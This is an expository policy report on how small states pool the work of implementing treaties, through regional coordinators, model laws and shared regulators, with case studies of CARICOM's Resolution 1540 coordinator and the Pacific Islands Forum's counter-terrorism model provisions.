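# Sharing treaty implementation among small states: regional coordinators, model laws and joint regulators

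## What treaties require of small states and how they share the work

Many treaties require governments to take action as well as avoid prohibited conduct. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 must make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on its territory, name an office to deal with the treaty's international body, open its chemical industry to inspection and submit declarations every year. These duties apply whether the state has 300 million inhabitants or 12,000. In the smallest states, a few dozen senior officials run the whole government, and the person who answers letters about chemical weapons may also handle customs, fisheries talks and the UN climate negotiations.

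Groups of small states have responded by carrying out part or all of a treaty duty through one shared person, text or body. These arrangements range from a regional official who helps with the paperwork to a single regulator whose licences and fines bind companies in several countries.

Some proposals for an international agency for advanced AI, which does not yet exist, would require each state to have a national law and a national authority in order to join or share in the benefits. It is unclear whether several small states could meet this requirement through one shared regulator, and which duties each would still have to perform itself.

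### Five duties, and why they cost the same everywhere

A regime of this kind usually creates five separate jobs.

1. A statute. Parliament has to pass implementing legislation, the domestic law that gives effect to the treaty. It defines what the treaty forbids or controls, says who needs a licence and gives officials their powers.
2. A named authority. One office, the national authority, grants the licences, keeps the records and corresponds with the international body.
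3. Inspectors. Somebody with the right training and a legal power of entry has to visit the laboratory, the port or the hangar.
4. Penalties. Breaches must carry fines or prison terms, and that takes investigators, prosecutors and a court that can follow technical evidence.
5. Reports. The authority files declarations and answers questionnaires, often every year.

Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. It requires most of the items on this list at once, which *Implementing Resolution 1540* (Scheinman 2008) calls a "daunting task" for many states.

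Very little of the work shrinks with the population. An export control act needs the same definitions, offences and powers for a country with one port as for a country with fifty, and the annual declaration form is the same. Inspection is a partial exception, since a state with two regulated sites needs fewer visits than a state with two thousand. But it still needs at least one person who understands the subject, and a second for when the first is ill or related to the site manager. Dornan and Newton Cain (2013) make the general point about government services in *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific*, observing that nobody expects Nauru, with 10,000 people, to employ a brain surgeon, and that an independent regulator of electricity prices can be just as far out of reach.

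As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a national authority has six staff and each post costs $60,000 a year, including office, travel and equipment, for a total of $360,000. If six states shared the same office equally, each would pay $60,000. Each might also spend $40,000 at home on a part-time contact official and travel to meetings, bringing its total to $100,000.

| Population | Cost per head, own office | Cost per head, one-sixth share | Cost per head, share plus home costs |
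|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | $30.00 | $5.00 | $8.33 |
| 100,000 | $3.60 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| 5 million | $0.07 | $0.01 | $0.02 |

The state of 5 million has no reason to share the work. The state of 12,000 saves a lot, but if all six partners are that small, they still pay more per head ($5.00 before home costs) than the state of 100,000 pays alone. If one state of 100,000 joins five states of 12,000, splitting the bill by population instead of equally raises the larger state's share from $60,000 to $225,000, and it may doubt that joining is worthwhile.

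Staff shortages are also a bigger problem than money. A state with forty senior officials that assigns two of them to one treaty has committed a twentieth of its senior staff, and there are dozens of treaties. Ratajczyk's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Regional aviation safety organisations* (2014), reports an estimate by an official of a regional accident investigation body that 50 to 60 states lack the resources and expertise for a permanent air accident investigation authority of their own. If the rules required one, Ratajczyk expects that these states would either notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, that they do not comply, or set up a one-person office that meets the requirement on paper but could not investigate a crash.

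### The degrees of pooling

States can share the five jobs to different degrees. In the most limited arrangement, a regional coordinator helps several states report, draft laws and train staff but makes no decisions for them. A model law is a draft statute that lawyers write once for several states. A shared inspectorate employs experts who inspect and advise, while a shared regulator goes further by granting licences or imposing fines itself. In the fullest arrangement, the group deals with the international body as one party, either because a regional organisation joins the treaty or because the members sign a single agreement with that body.

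| Degree | Who writes the law | Who decides | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional coordinator | Each state, with help | Each state | Each state |
| Model law | Regional drafters propose, each parliament enacts | Each state | Each state |
| Shared inspectorate | Each state, often from a common text | Each state, on the inspectorate's advice | Each state |
| Shared regulator | Each parliament, or a regional treaty to which each parliament gives force | The regional body | Usually still each state, towards the other treaty parties |
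| Joint membership or joint agreement | The group, through regional law or matching national laws | The regional body, or the members together | Whoever the treaty or agreement names |

Moving from a shared inspectorate to a shared regulator is hard. Ratajczyk distinguishes delegating tasks from delegating the power to decide, and finds that aviation bodies with binding powers are much harder to set up than advisory ones. Even rich countries commonly delegate tasks. At one point, private designees did more than 90 percent of the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification work. European Union law also lets national aviation authorities contract out inspections, but the contractor may not issue the certificate.

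Handing over the decision needs a clear basis in statute, because an office cannot pass on a power that parliament has given it without legal authority to do so. Sweden, Norway and Denmark ran into a version of this problem with the airline SAS, which they oversee through a joint flight safety office. The three national authorities signed the airline's operating certificate together. When ICAO audited Norway in 2006, the auditors found no evidence that the arrangement had a proper legal basis or that Norway had a means of checking that its obligations were met. Ratajczyk also objects that three signatures on one certificate leave nobody clearly in charge. He would have the states either name one of themselves to act for all or give the job to a regional body. Small states should expect to find the same gap, since three wealthy governments with long experience of cooperation left it open.

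### Why a treaty needs an act, and how a model law becomes one

Most small island states of the Caribbean and many in the Pacific inherited the English common law, under which ministers sign and ratify treaties and parliament makes law. If ratification alone changed domestic law, a government could create new crimes by signing a document abroad, without a vote in parliament. Courts therefore treat a ratified treaty as binding on the state in its dealings with other states, but as having no direct force against the people who live there. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, stated in a Canadian case of 1937 that the executive can make a treaty, but that carrying it out requires legislation wherever it alters domestic law.

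As a result, a customs officer may know that a shipment breaches the treaty but have no power to seize it, and the prosecutor has no offence to charge, unless an older act covers the case. Some other constitutions give ratified treaties the force of law directly, but treaties seldom fix prison terms, so the penalties usually still need a statute.

A model law shortens only the first stage of this process. Drafters at a regional body write the text, and ministers from the member states may endorse it at a meeting, which is a political commitment with no legal effect. Each attorney general's office then fits the offences to the local criminal code, names the office that will act as national authority, sets fines in local currency and checks the text against the constitution. Cabinet approves a bill, parliament debates and passes it, and the head of state assents. Often the act still needs a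 commencement order signed by a minister, and regulations that set out forms and fees.

A bill can stall at any of these points, and a parliament may amend it. In a hypothetical case, six states that start from one text could easily end up with four acts, two of which differ on a key definition and one of which has never come into force. The number of model laws written is therefore a poor guide to the law that a border official can use. The regional drafters cannot fix this. In every aviation body that Ratajczyk reviewed, the states remained responsible for adopting the rules the body had drafted.

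### Who answers when the shared body fails

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party must perform its treaties in good faith and may not use its internal law to excuse a failure to do so. A government is therefore still in breach if its parliament never reached the implementing bill. A group of states also cannot rearrange their duties among themselves at the expense of states outside the group, because an agreement does not bind a state that has not consented to it.

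The law of state responsibility leads to the same conclusion. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, set out the rules in its 2001 articles, which Ratajczyk applies to regional regulators. A state is responsible when an act or omission breaches one of its obligations and international law attributes that conduct to it. The conduct of a body outside government counts as the state's own if national law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it was acting in that capacity. A state can be responsible even if the breach causes no damage, though Ratajczyk thinks nobody is likely to bring an aviation safety case without it.

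ICAO has the strictest position on delegation. Under its safety oversight manual, a state may delegate tasks and functions to a regional body but never its responsibility, however much authority it delegates. ICAO applies the same principle in its audits. After auditing the European Union's aviation safety agency, it attached the findings to each member state's audit results.

A regional organisation, however, is often a legal person in its own right, which complicates the question of who is responsible. The commission addressed this in a second set of articles, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in full as the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organization* (2011). Membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act. Under Article 62, a state is responsible if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or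 led that party to rely on its responsibility, and even then its liability is presumed to be secondary. Under Article 61, a state is also responsible if it uses the organisation's competence to avoid its own obligation, by causing the organisation to do what the state itself could not lawfully do. These articles are not a treaty, and Ratajczyk regards them as more a development of the law than a record of it.

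The two sets of rules are consistent if responsibility depends on whose duty was broken. If the state had the duty before the regional body existed, the body acts as the state's agent and the state is responsible for the body's conduct. Ratajczyk takes this view of aviation, drawing on the international lawyer Ian Brownlie, who argued that a joint agency is simply one of the facts from which its members' responsibility may follow. The reasoning should also apply to other treaties that place duties on states, although few courts have tested it.

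A treaty can provide otherwise, and Article 64 of the 2011 text gives way to such special rules. They take at least three forms:

- Transfer between states. Article 83bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, lets the state where an aircraft is registered pass certain duties to the state where its operator is based, and relieves the first state of responsibility for them. Other parties to the article must respect the transfer once they have had due notice. Only states can make such agreements, so a regional body cannot take over the duty in its own name.
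- Divided membership. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea admits organisations such as the European Union, which declare the matters on which their members have given them competence. Responsibility for a breach then lies with whoever holds the competence.
- Joint liability. When Iraq and Jordan set up the airline Arab Air Cargo in 1983, Jordan kept the aircraft register for both. ICAO accepted this on terms that made the two governments jointly and severally bound, so that a third state could bring its complaint to either.

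The third form gives outsiders more to hold on to than an ordinary national register does, which may be why ICAO could accept it.

A state remains responsible for work it delegates to a regional body, so ICAO expects it to keep enough expertise to monitor that body. Taken literally, this could bring back the cost that pooling was supposed to remove. Ratajczyk argues for lighter means, such as regular reports, a seat on a supervisory board and periodic audits, and warns that duplicating the experts in every capital would defeat the purpose. He also suspects that retaining responsibility discourages governments from creating strong regional bodies, since they would answer for decisions they no longer make. But it gives them a reason to fund such bodies properly.

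### The evidence on regional services

Economists at the World Bank have made much of the case for sharing. *Small states, smart solutions* (2008), a World Bank volume of case studies by Edgardo Favaro, treats smallness as a handicap that governments can ease through trade, by obtaining services such as justice or banking supervision from abroad. Favaro (2012), in *Using Regional Institutions to Improve the Quality of Public Services*, applies the idea to governments that subcontract services to regional organisations. The main expected benefit is better quality, though costs may also fall. The usual example is the Eastern Caribbean, which has a regional central bank and a shared communications authority.

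The Pacific record is less encouraging. Dornan and Newton Cain examined all 20 pooling initiatives they could identify in the region and interviewed people involved in many of them. They judged that 11 had achieved some success, eight had mainly failed and one was too new to assess. The successes tended to provide something non-commercial that no government or firm already supplied well, such as the University of the South Pacific, joint fisheries management and regional audits. The failures included a regional airline and a shipping line, where the members quarrelled over who benefited, and a plan to buy fuel in bulk that ended when donor money ran out.

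Their explanation is that nobody can compel a Pacific state to join or stay, so each member must see a net gain at all times. Pooling can cost a state what economists call sovereignty benefits, meaning the aid money, jobs and local contracts that come with a national office. These are large where aid pays for about half of government spending, as in Nauru, or 65 percent, as in Tuvalu. A few civil servants close to ministers lose from pooling, while the public gains but hardly notices. Governments also worry about control, because a regional body that answers to many members with conflicting priorities can start to pursue its own aims, and more easily when somebody else pays. Donors supplied over 80 percent of the initiatives' funding on average. The regional audit scheme collected NZ$2,600 in membership fees towards a budget of NZ$3.2 million, and several governments resisted paying $1,000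 a year to a shared telecommunications regulatory centre.

The authors nonetheless defend the region's untidy set of overlapping groupings, because a service that fails can close without bringing down the others. They also think smaller groupings are more likely to succeed. Their journal version, *Regional Service Delivery among Pacific Island Countries* (2014), draws on the same 20 cases.

How far this applies to treaty work is uncertain. Like the successful initiatives, a treaty authority is non-commercial and fills a gap. But it also makes decisions that ministers may want to keep for themselves, and most of the 20 initiatives do not regulate anyone. Three are closer to a treaty authority. The Micronesia Shipping Commission, through which three states regulate international shipping services, counts as a success and runs without significant donor funding. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office,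 which had eight members and too little demand for its services, counts as a failure. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are eight states that jointly limit tuna fishing by allotting each member a number of fishing days. Their arrangement also counts as a success and costs less than a million Australian dollars a year. But members issue the days themselves, and Kiribati issued more than its share when it grew unhappy with its allotment.

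## The CARICOM coordinator for Security Council Resolution 1540

A regional coordinator is the cheapest way for small states to share treaty implementation, because it requires only one salary and no changes to national law. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a group of fifteen mostly small states and territories, tried this with Resolution 1540. From 2009 O'Neil Hamilton, a former Jamaican diplomat, helped its members report to the UN, review their statutes and train their customs officers. Governments submitted reports much more readily than they passed laws.

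### What the resolution orders

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every UN member. Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds states without their signature. Its main duties are in the first three operative paragraphs, the numbered paragraphs that contain a resolution's decisions.

1. Paragraph 1 forbids states to support non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a state's authority, in getting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.
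2. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance.
3. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons and the materials that go into them. States must account for these materials and guard them, police their borders, and control exports and trans-shipment (moving cargo from one ship to another in port), with penalties for breaches.

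A government complies with paragraph 1 by not giving the support it prohibits, and one well-drafted criminal statute can satisfy most of paragraph 2. Paragraph 3 is much harder for a small administration because the work is continuous. It requires licensing officers, an up-to-date list of controlled goods, and customs staff who can recognise an item on that list when it arrives in a container of spare parts.

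The wording on reports is softer. The Council "called upon" states to submit a first report by 28 October 2004 to the new 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's fifteen members. According to the Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, states choose the format themselves. The Committee's experts then enter what they learn in a matrix, a long table with a row for each duty and a column for each kind of weapon. An X means that the Committee considers the state to have taken the required steps or to have cited a specific legal basis for them, though the Committee warns that an X does not prove full compliance. A question mark means that the law cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. A blank means that the Committee has too little information, and the state may still have a law that nobody reported.

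In Resolution 1977 (2011) the Security Council encouraged regional organisations to name a contact or coordinator for implementing Resolution 1540, and it continued to support regional cooperation in Resolutions 2325 (2016) and 2663 (2022). But it left the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 of Resolution 1540 with "all States", and in each follow-up resolution it again called on governments that had not submitted a first report to do so. In Resolution 2663 the Council also asked for more attention to enforcement, finance and national export controls, as the 1540 Committee (2025) noted in the papers for a workshop in Cuba. A regional organisation may therefore do much of the work, but the Committee still opens a separate file for each state.

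### From missed deadlines to a shared official

Most CARICOM members missed the October 2004 reporting deadline, and some had still not reported by mid-2008. Many other states were also late. The 1540 Committee had received 86 reports by December 2004, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chair of Monitoring Body Created to Combat Proliferation* (2004). The Committee (2006) counted 129 states that had reported by April 2006 and 62 that had not.

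According to a CARICOM press release reported in Stabroek News' *CARICOM states moving together to implement WMD non-proliferation* (2011), the CARICOM ambassadors at the UN recommended in June 2008 that the region carry out the resolution collectively, because members lacked the legal, regulatory and administrative capacity to do it alone. For the 2007 Cricket World Cup, which several Caribbean states hosted together, CARICOM leaders had adopted a regional security plan that pooled police and soldiers. Hamilton, who had coordinated the diplomatic side of that effort, said that the committee in charge of Resolution 1540 looked to the plan for ways to work around the same shortages.

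Sources date the start of the programme to either June 2009 or January 2010. A cable from the US Embassy in Kingston, *OAS-CARICOM UNSCR 1540 Workshop* (2009), helps to reconcile the dates. CARICOM asked the Security Council in October 2008 for help with legislation, a regional coordinator and a series of workshops, and the embassy reported that the United States and Canada had responded to every point. Hamilton, the coordinator, was "newly-installed" when he introduced himself to officials from 12 governments at a Kingston workshop on 15 to 17 June 2009. He planned to visit all 12 countries within eight months. CARICOM's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC) Resolution 1540* puts the formal start of the programme in January 2010, about half a year after he became coordinator and towards the end of the period he had planned for those visits.

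### What the coordinator did

Hamilton's first task was to find a contact official in each capital, because a coordinator can draft a report but the government has to check it, sign it and send it through its mission in New York. After the Kingston workshop, the embassy expected every CARICOM government to have a confirmed contact within 60 days. Through these contacts, the coordinator could press for overdue reports and collect the statutes the Committee wanted to see.

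The legal review came next. CARICOM said at the time that no member had a comprehensive national export-control law and that implementation was "still lagging". The Centre for International Trade and Security at the University of Georgia, in the United States, agreed to spend a year on the problem, working through the 1540 Committee. Its staff would review each member's laws on paper against the resolution, list the gaps in physical protection, finance, export controls and border security, and propose a model legal framework for the region. The framework was meant only as a reference for national drafters. Hamilton would identify the training and staff that governments would need to run the new controls.

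Export controls also need a control list, which names the goods that may not leave the country without a licence. Most are dual-use goods, such as certain valves, chemicals or laboratory equipment, which have ordinary commercial uses but could also help to make a weapon. Without a list, customs officers have nothing to check shipping documents against. A conference described in Wilton Park's *Strengthening strategic trade controls in the Caribbean* therefore set out to develop a licensing framework and the outline of a common list for CARICOM states. The programme's list became the Caribbean Control List.

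In slides for an April 2019 workshop of Caribbean parliamentarians, Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention*, Hamilton wrote that the list is not a legal prohibition or a formal regulation in any member state. He still credited it with a "measurable impact", but gave no measurement. In 2017 the UN's regional disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, UNLIREC, launched a competing guide to control lists for the Caribbean, based on the region's actual trade patterns. A regional list can save a ministry months of technical work, but only if a national law refers to it. In December 2020 the 1540 Committee (2020) put question marks against Jamaica's control lists for all three kinds of weapon. The only law it cited there was a section of the Customs Act on exporting arms, ammunition and military stores.

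The programme could train officials before parliaments had passed the necessary laws. In July 2010 it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the University of the West Indies to run what CARICOM called the first Caribbean course in commodity identification, which teaches officers to recognise sensitive goods. Plans for 2011 included exercises for customs officials with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and courses on risk analysis with the World Customs Organization. The organisers also presented the training as useful against gun and drug smuggling, which made it easier for police and customs chiefs to release staff.

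Outsiders paid for most of this. American and Canadian government departments sponsored the 2009 workshop, and Canada's support since 2015 comes to more than CAD 1.1 million, according to Hamilton's slides. That is a little over CAD 300,000 a year, or around CAD 20,000 a year for each CARICOM member. Among other things, the money paid for regional science workshops, training in how to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, and help for governments in using that treaty's assistance database. All of these are useful and can be done without passing legislation.

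### Reports filed and laws passed

The Committee's matrices can be used to compare reports and laws state by state. The last two columns of the table below count only the entries that the Committee marked with an X. The entries for Jamaica, Grenada and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines date from December 2020, and those for Saint Lucia date from January 2015.

| State | First report | Later reports | Weapons whose manufacture is a crime | Export-control law covers |
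|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | April 2005 | May 2013, June 2015 | Nuclear | Nuclear items |
| Grenada | September 2005 | None | Nuclear, chemical, biological | Chemical items |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | September 2008 | April 2020 | Chemical, biological | Chemical items |
| Saint Lucia | December 2009 | None by January 2015 | Nuclear, chemical | Chemical items |

Trinidad and Tobago, one of the region's main industrial economies, filed its first report on 7 April 2006, according to the 1540 Committee. All five states reported after the original deadline, Saint Lucia by more than five years.

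No state in the table has export controls for all three kinds of weapon, and the row for catch-all clauses is blank for all four. A catch-all clause lets officials stop an unlisted item if they suspect that it is meant for a weapons programme. Some of the laws that the Committee found were written for another purpose. Its main evidence that Jamaica bans chemical weapons is the Firearms Act of 1967, which restricts ammunition containing noxious gas, and the Committee put a question mark beside it. Saint Lucia's central statute is a 2005 act on pesticides and toxic chemicals, which the 1540 Committee (2015) noted was designed partly to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Laws can also take years to come into force after they are passed. Saint Lucia's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2003 took effect only in 2008, through a commencement order.

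Hamilton's own assessment was harsher. In 2012 he wrote that no CARICOM state had a comprehensive export-control law. In the 2019 slides he named only two members with relevant legislation: Jamaica, for its 2015 nuclear safety act, and Grenada, whose law he considered too weak to support enforcement. He added that Trinidad and Tobago, despite its large petrochemical industry, had no legal framework directly addressing the misuse of dual-use materials.

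The matrices suggest that Hamilton counted too few laws. For Saint Vincent, the 1540 Committee (2020) listed a Biological Weapons Act of 1992, a Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act of 2003 with penalties up to life imprisonment, and an act of 2015 on terrorist and proliferation finance. The first two are older than Resolution 1540. Hamilton may have meant only laws that regulate trade in dual-use materials, but the 2003 act contains lists of controlled chemicals, and the Committee accepted it as an export control. His view of Grenada is also hard to reconcile with the record. He described its legislation as mainly concerned with paragraph 3, whereas the 1540 Committee (2020) found the strongest coverage under paragraph 2, because of a Terrorism Act of 2012 and a Chemical Weapons Act of 2013. The 2013 act also provides for export licences and end-user checks, but only for chemicals.

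His broader conclusion still holds after these corrections. By December 2020 Jamaica, Grenada and Saint Vincent each had several relevant acts, but none had an export-control law that covered nuclear, chemical and biological items together. According to another presentation from the 2019 workshop, published by Parliamentarians for Global Action, 28 percent of matrix measures were in place across the Caribbean in 2011 and 29 percent in 2016, despite steady workshops, training and legal advice in those years. Progress worldwide had been faster in the preceding period. By the count of the 1540 Committee (2011), only 32 countries had laws on making nuclear materials in 2006, but 71 had them by 2009 and over 120 by 2011. This comparison is rough, because part of that rise must reflect better reporting by states that already had laws.

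Some states have made progress since, mostly on radiation safety. Belize's *Radiation Safety and Security Act* (2020) prohibits the non-peaceful use of ionising radiation and creates a regulatory office and a licensing system. Saint Lucia launched its own regulatory body in December 2024, according to Caribbean National Weekly. These measures close part of the gap on radioactive material, but do not control the export of chemical or biological items.

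### Would the reports have come anyway?

Hamilton has claimed that Caribbean reporting would not have risen without the programme. He ran it, and its funding depended on visible results, so the claim needs checking against the dates.

Four of the five states above had filed their first report before the coordinator took up the post in June 2009. One of them, Saint Vincent, reported in September 2008, after the ambassadors had proposed collective action, so at most the proposal may have prompted its report. Only Saint Lucia fits the claim well, with a first report less than six months after the Kingston workshop. These dates do not support the claim for the region as a whole, although the five states are about a third of CARICOM's members and the pattern could differ in the others.

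The case that the coordinator helped is stronger for the later reports. Jamaica sent further information in 2013 and 2015 and Saint Vincent in 2020, when each had already met the formal request and faced little pressure to do more. Saint Vincent's update listed sections of acts, fines in local currency and the agencies responsible, and a regional official who knew the Committee's matrix could have made it much easier to compile. But Hamilton was not the only source of help. Jamaica's 2015 report came six months after a national round table in Kingston that UNLIREC had organised with the government, and the Committee's experts were also available to any state that asked.

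In 2024, two decades after the deadline, the 1540 Committee was still discussing states that had never filed a report, so time alone does not ensure that every state reports. The coordinator therefore probably helped the last CARICOM states report sooner and improved the updates. A proper test would compare CARICOM with similar small states that had no regional help. The Pacific islands are the obvious candidates, but they received legal assistance from the Pacific Islands Forum.

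Reports understandably came more easily than laws. One official can write a report in a few weeks from existing material, in any format, and it changes nobody's rights. A coordinator can do most of the drafting and reuse the structure for the next country. An export-control act has to get through cabinet and parliament and then needs a budget for licensing staff, and Hamilton had no authority over any of these steps.

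### Why so few laws followed

Three common explanations for the missing laws are that governments did not care enough, that they had too few drafters, and that they depended on donors who paid for other things.

Hamilton himself put much of the blame on priorities. His 2019 slides list the difficulty of making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats look important next to guns, drugs, gangs and transnational crime. For a minister in Kingston or Port of Spain this ranking is reasonable, since gun violence kills people there every week and no one has attacked a Caribbean state with a nerve agent. The Stimson Center's independent study *The Arms Trade Treaty and the Caribbean Community* (2018) similarly found that CARICOM states were slow to carry out that treaty because it was not a national priority and because they lacked capacity and resources. The Arms Trade Treaty covers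 the guns that Caribbean voters worry about, so the remoteness of a threat cannot be the only reason for low priority. Governments may give little weight to international paperwork of any kind.

CARICOM governments do have too few legislative drafters. Grenada asked the Committee for legislative help in October 2013, three months after a Committee visit. UNLIREC then studied the country's laws and presented its conclusions to the attorney general's office in June 2014, at a meeting the CARICOM coordinator attended (UNLIREC, *Grenada makes progress in implementing UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, 2014). In Jamaica, a London-based non-profit, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, helped the government run a workshop in April 2016 on legislation for Resolution 1540 and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. More than four years later, the Committee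 still had no Jamaican chemical or biological weapons act to cite. Free drafting advice did not solve the problem, perhaps because the same few government lawyers still have to handle a foreign expert's text.

In the Committee's matrices, all four states in the table have a full row of X marks for laws against financing weapons of mass destruction. Finance bills and export-control bills go through the same small legal departments and crowded parliamentary calendars, so thin staffing cannot fully explain the difference between the two kinds of law. The consequences of inaction also differ between them. All four states belong to the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates its members' laws on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. It is part of a global network that publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat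 transactions with a listed country as riskier. Listing is a serious threat to an island that depends on tourism, remittances and offshore finance.

The 1540 Committee has nothing comparable. It is not a sanctions committee, and it does not investigate or prosecute violations. It states on every matrix that the document is not a tool for measuring compliance. A government that never passes an export-control act remains in breach of a binding resolution, but it loses no trade, aid or membership as a result. Low priority and weak consequences are therefore hard to separate as reasons for inaction, because ministers give priority to laws when failing to pass them would harm the country.

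Jamaica's nuclear act, the region's most substantial new law in these years, also had causes outside the programme. The CARICOM coordinator may have helped, but Jamaica has a research reactor that would have needed a regulator anyway. In January 2014 Jamaica signed an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on low-enriched uranium for the reactor, and Parliament passed the act in July 2015. According to the IAEA, the new regulator began work in September 2017 as the first national nuclear regulatory body in the English-speaking Caribbean. Detailed regulations, which the IAEA supported and reviewed, followed in 2019. Even with IAEA support and a clear domestic use for the rules, Jamaica took about four years to get from the act to the regulations.

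Dependence on donors also shaped the programme. Donors could pay for courses, studies and travel, which produced results within a grant period, but they could not secure parliamentary time, and a government that had not paid for the model framework had less reason to use it. Donors also chose whom to help. UNLIREC's American-funded assistance package covered Belize, the Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago, leaving out most of the smallest island states (UNLIREC 2015). Still, Grenada and Jamaica, which received the most outside attention, are also the two whose legislation Hamilton singled out. The money may have helped, or donors may have picked governments that were already willing, but the available record does not show which.

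It is also unclear whether the post still exists. *Mr. O'Neil Hamilton*, a profile from the University of the West Indies' Centre for Biosecurity Studies, lists Hamilton as the "immediate former" regional coordinator and now head of a non-proliferation initiative at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, but names no successor. In December 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) trained officials from 27 Latin American and Caribbean countries in Panama City, with European Union funding. UNODA's *Training Course for UNSCR 1540 Points of Contact in Latin America* mentions the Organization of American States among the bodies that offered help, but not a CARICOM coordinator. The last such training for CARICOM states alone was in 2019. The Organization of American States does have a regional coordinator for the resolution, who sits on the advisory board of the journal *1540 Compass*. If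 CARICOM has let its own post lapse, its members now depend on help from bodies that serve the whole hemisphere.

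## The Pacific Islands Forum's model provisions and legal advisers

Pacific island states had to implement Resolution 1540 with as few officials as Caribbean states, and across far greater distances. Several regional bodies shared the work instead of a single coordinator, each taking the part closest to its usual business. The Secretariat of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political organisation, offered its members a model law on terrorism and organised crime, and at least six states enacted a version of it between 2004 and 2013. CARICOM's export-control framework did not get that far, but the Pacific law dealt mainly with crimes, which are the easier part of the resolution to implement.

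### Who does what

The Forum has 18 members: 14 small island states, Australia, New Zealand, and the French territories of New Caledonia and French Polynesia. Its Secretariat in Suva, Fiji, deals with terrorism and organised crime. The Oceania Customs Organisation works with customs services. The Pacific Community, the region's scientific and technical agency, covers biosecurity, which on most islands means keeping out foreign pests and diseases. Senior government lawyers meet through the Pacific Islands Law Officers' Network (PILON). PILON's *Legal Resources* page links to members' statutes, so a drafter can see how a neighbour wrote the same law.

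Schloenhardt's *Legal Frameworks to Combat Organised Crime in the Pacific Islands* describes a separate police network of transnational crime units in 20 Pacific jurisdictions, set up in 2002, with a coordination centre in Apia, Samoa. The centre shares information and builds contacts. Its staff told Schloenhardt that it has little or no involvement in individual investigations and no formal role when one state asks another for legal help.

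Under Resolution 1540, government lawyers have to draft the prohibitions, customs officers have to check cargo, and agriculture and health officials have to control dangerous organisms. As Scheinman pointed out, the resolution mentions regional organisations only once, in its preamble, so in 2004 no Pacific body had a Security Council mandate to coordinate the work.

### A model law that predates the resolution

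The Forum's model law came out of Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution requires every UN member to make terrorist financing a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and report on what it has done. The Forum's leaders responded in August 2002 with the Nasonini Declaration, which committed members to carry out the Council's resolutions and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance.

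The resulting Counter Terrorism and Transnational Organised Crime Model Provisions are often dated 2002, but they seem to have been drafted a little later. In December 2002, Australia's foreign minister, Downer, announced in *Further Assistance to Combat Terrorism and Transnational Crime in Pacific Region* (2002) that Australia, New Zealand and the United States would support an expert group to write model legislation. Australia committed up to $150,000. New Zealand lent a legal drafter in 2003, and Schloenhardt dates the first draft to that year. By June 2004 the Forum's Secretary General, Greg Urwin, had told members that a text was ready for them to adapt, according to RNZ's *Forum members endorse regional efforts to combat crime* (2004).

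The drafters started from New Zealand's statutes. The acts that follow the model open with a long list of definitions, then set out terrorism offences and police powers, and then implement the international conventions against terrorism. Later parts deal with organised criminal groups, human trafficking and migrant smuggling.

The first draft was a year old when the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, so it cannot have been written to meet that resolution. It dealt with weapons of mass destruction as one of the things terrorists might use. Some of the conventions it implements help meet the resolution because they cover nuclear material and terrorist bombings, but Nauru, which enacted the model first, still had to add a part on nuclear material in 2008. The Secretariat issued a fuller version in July 2007, which Micronesia then used for a bill. In its matrix for Micronesia,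 the 1540 Committee lists that text as banning the possession of nuclear weapons but leaves the possession entries for chemical and biological weapons blank.

In May 2016 drafters and law enforcement officials met in Auckland to revise the provisions, eight years after the last small changes. Nola Faasau of the Forum Secretariat explained the reasons in an RNZ interview, *Pacific money laundering laws under revison*. A problem with banks had prompted the meeting, and most of the proposed changes concerned terrorist financing. FATF had put Vanuatu on its grey list of countries with weak controls, and the members wanted a text that matched FATF's recommendations. The meeting also discussed people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups. A UN committee expert spoke about weapons of mass destruction, and Faasau mentioned a recommendation to strengthen the provisions on them. Twelve years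 after Resolution 1540, the region's main model law still needed work on the resolution's central subject.

### Six versions of one text

Faasau said that "many" of the 14 island members had adapted the provisions. In a survey of Pacific legislation, Schloenhardt identified six acts built on the same model. Tuvalu passed one of them in 2009. The table compares how the other five treat one offence, taking part in an organised criminal group.

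| State | Year of act | Longest prison term | Difference from the common text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2004 | 20 years | Very little |
| Vanuatu | 2005 | 20 years | Sets no minimum size for the group, and the crime must be transnational |
| Kiribati | 2005 | 15 years | The prosecutor need not prove that taking part contributed to any crime |
| Niue | 2006 | 7 years | Much lower penalty |
| Tonga | 2013 | 25 years | Highest penalty; the act replaced an earlier one of 2005 |

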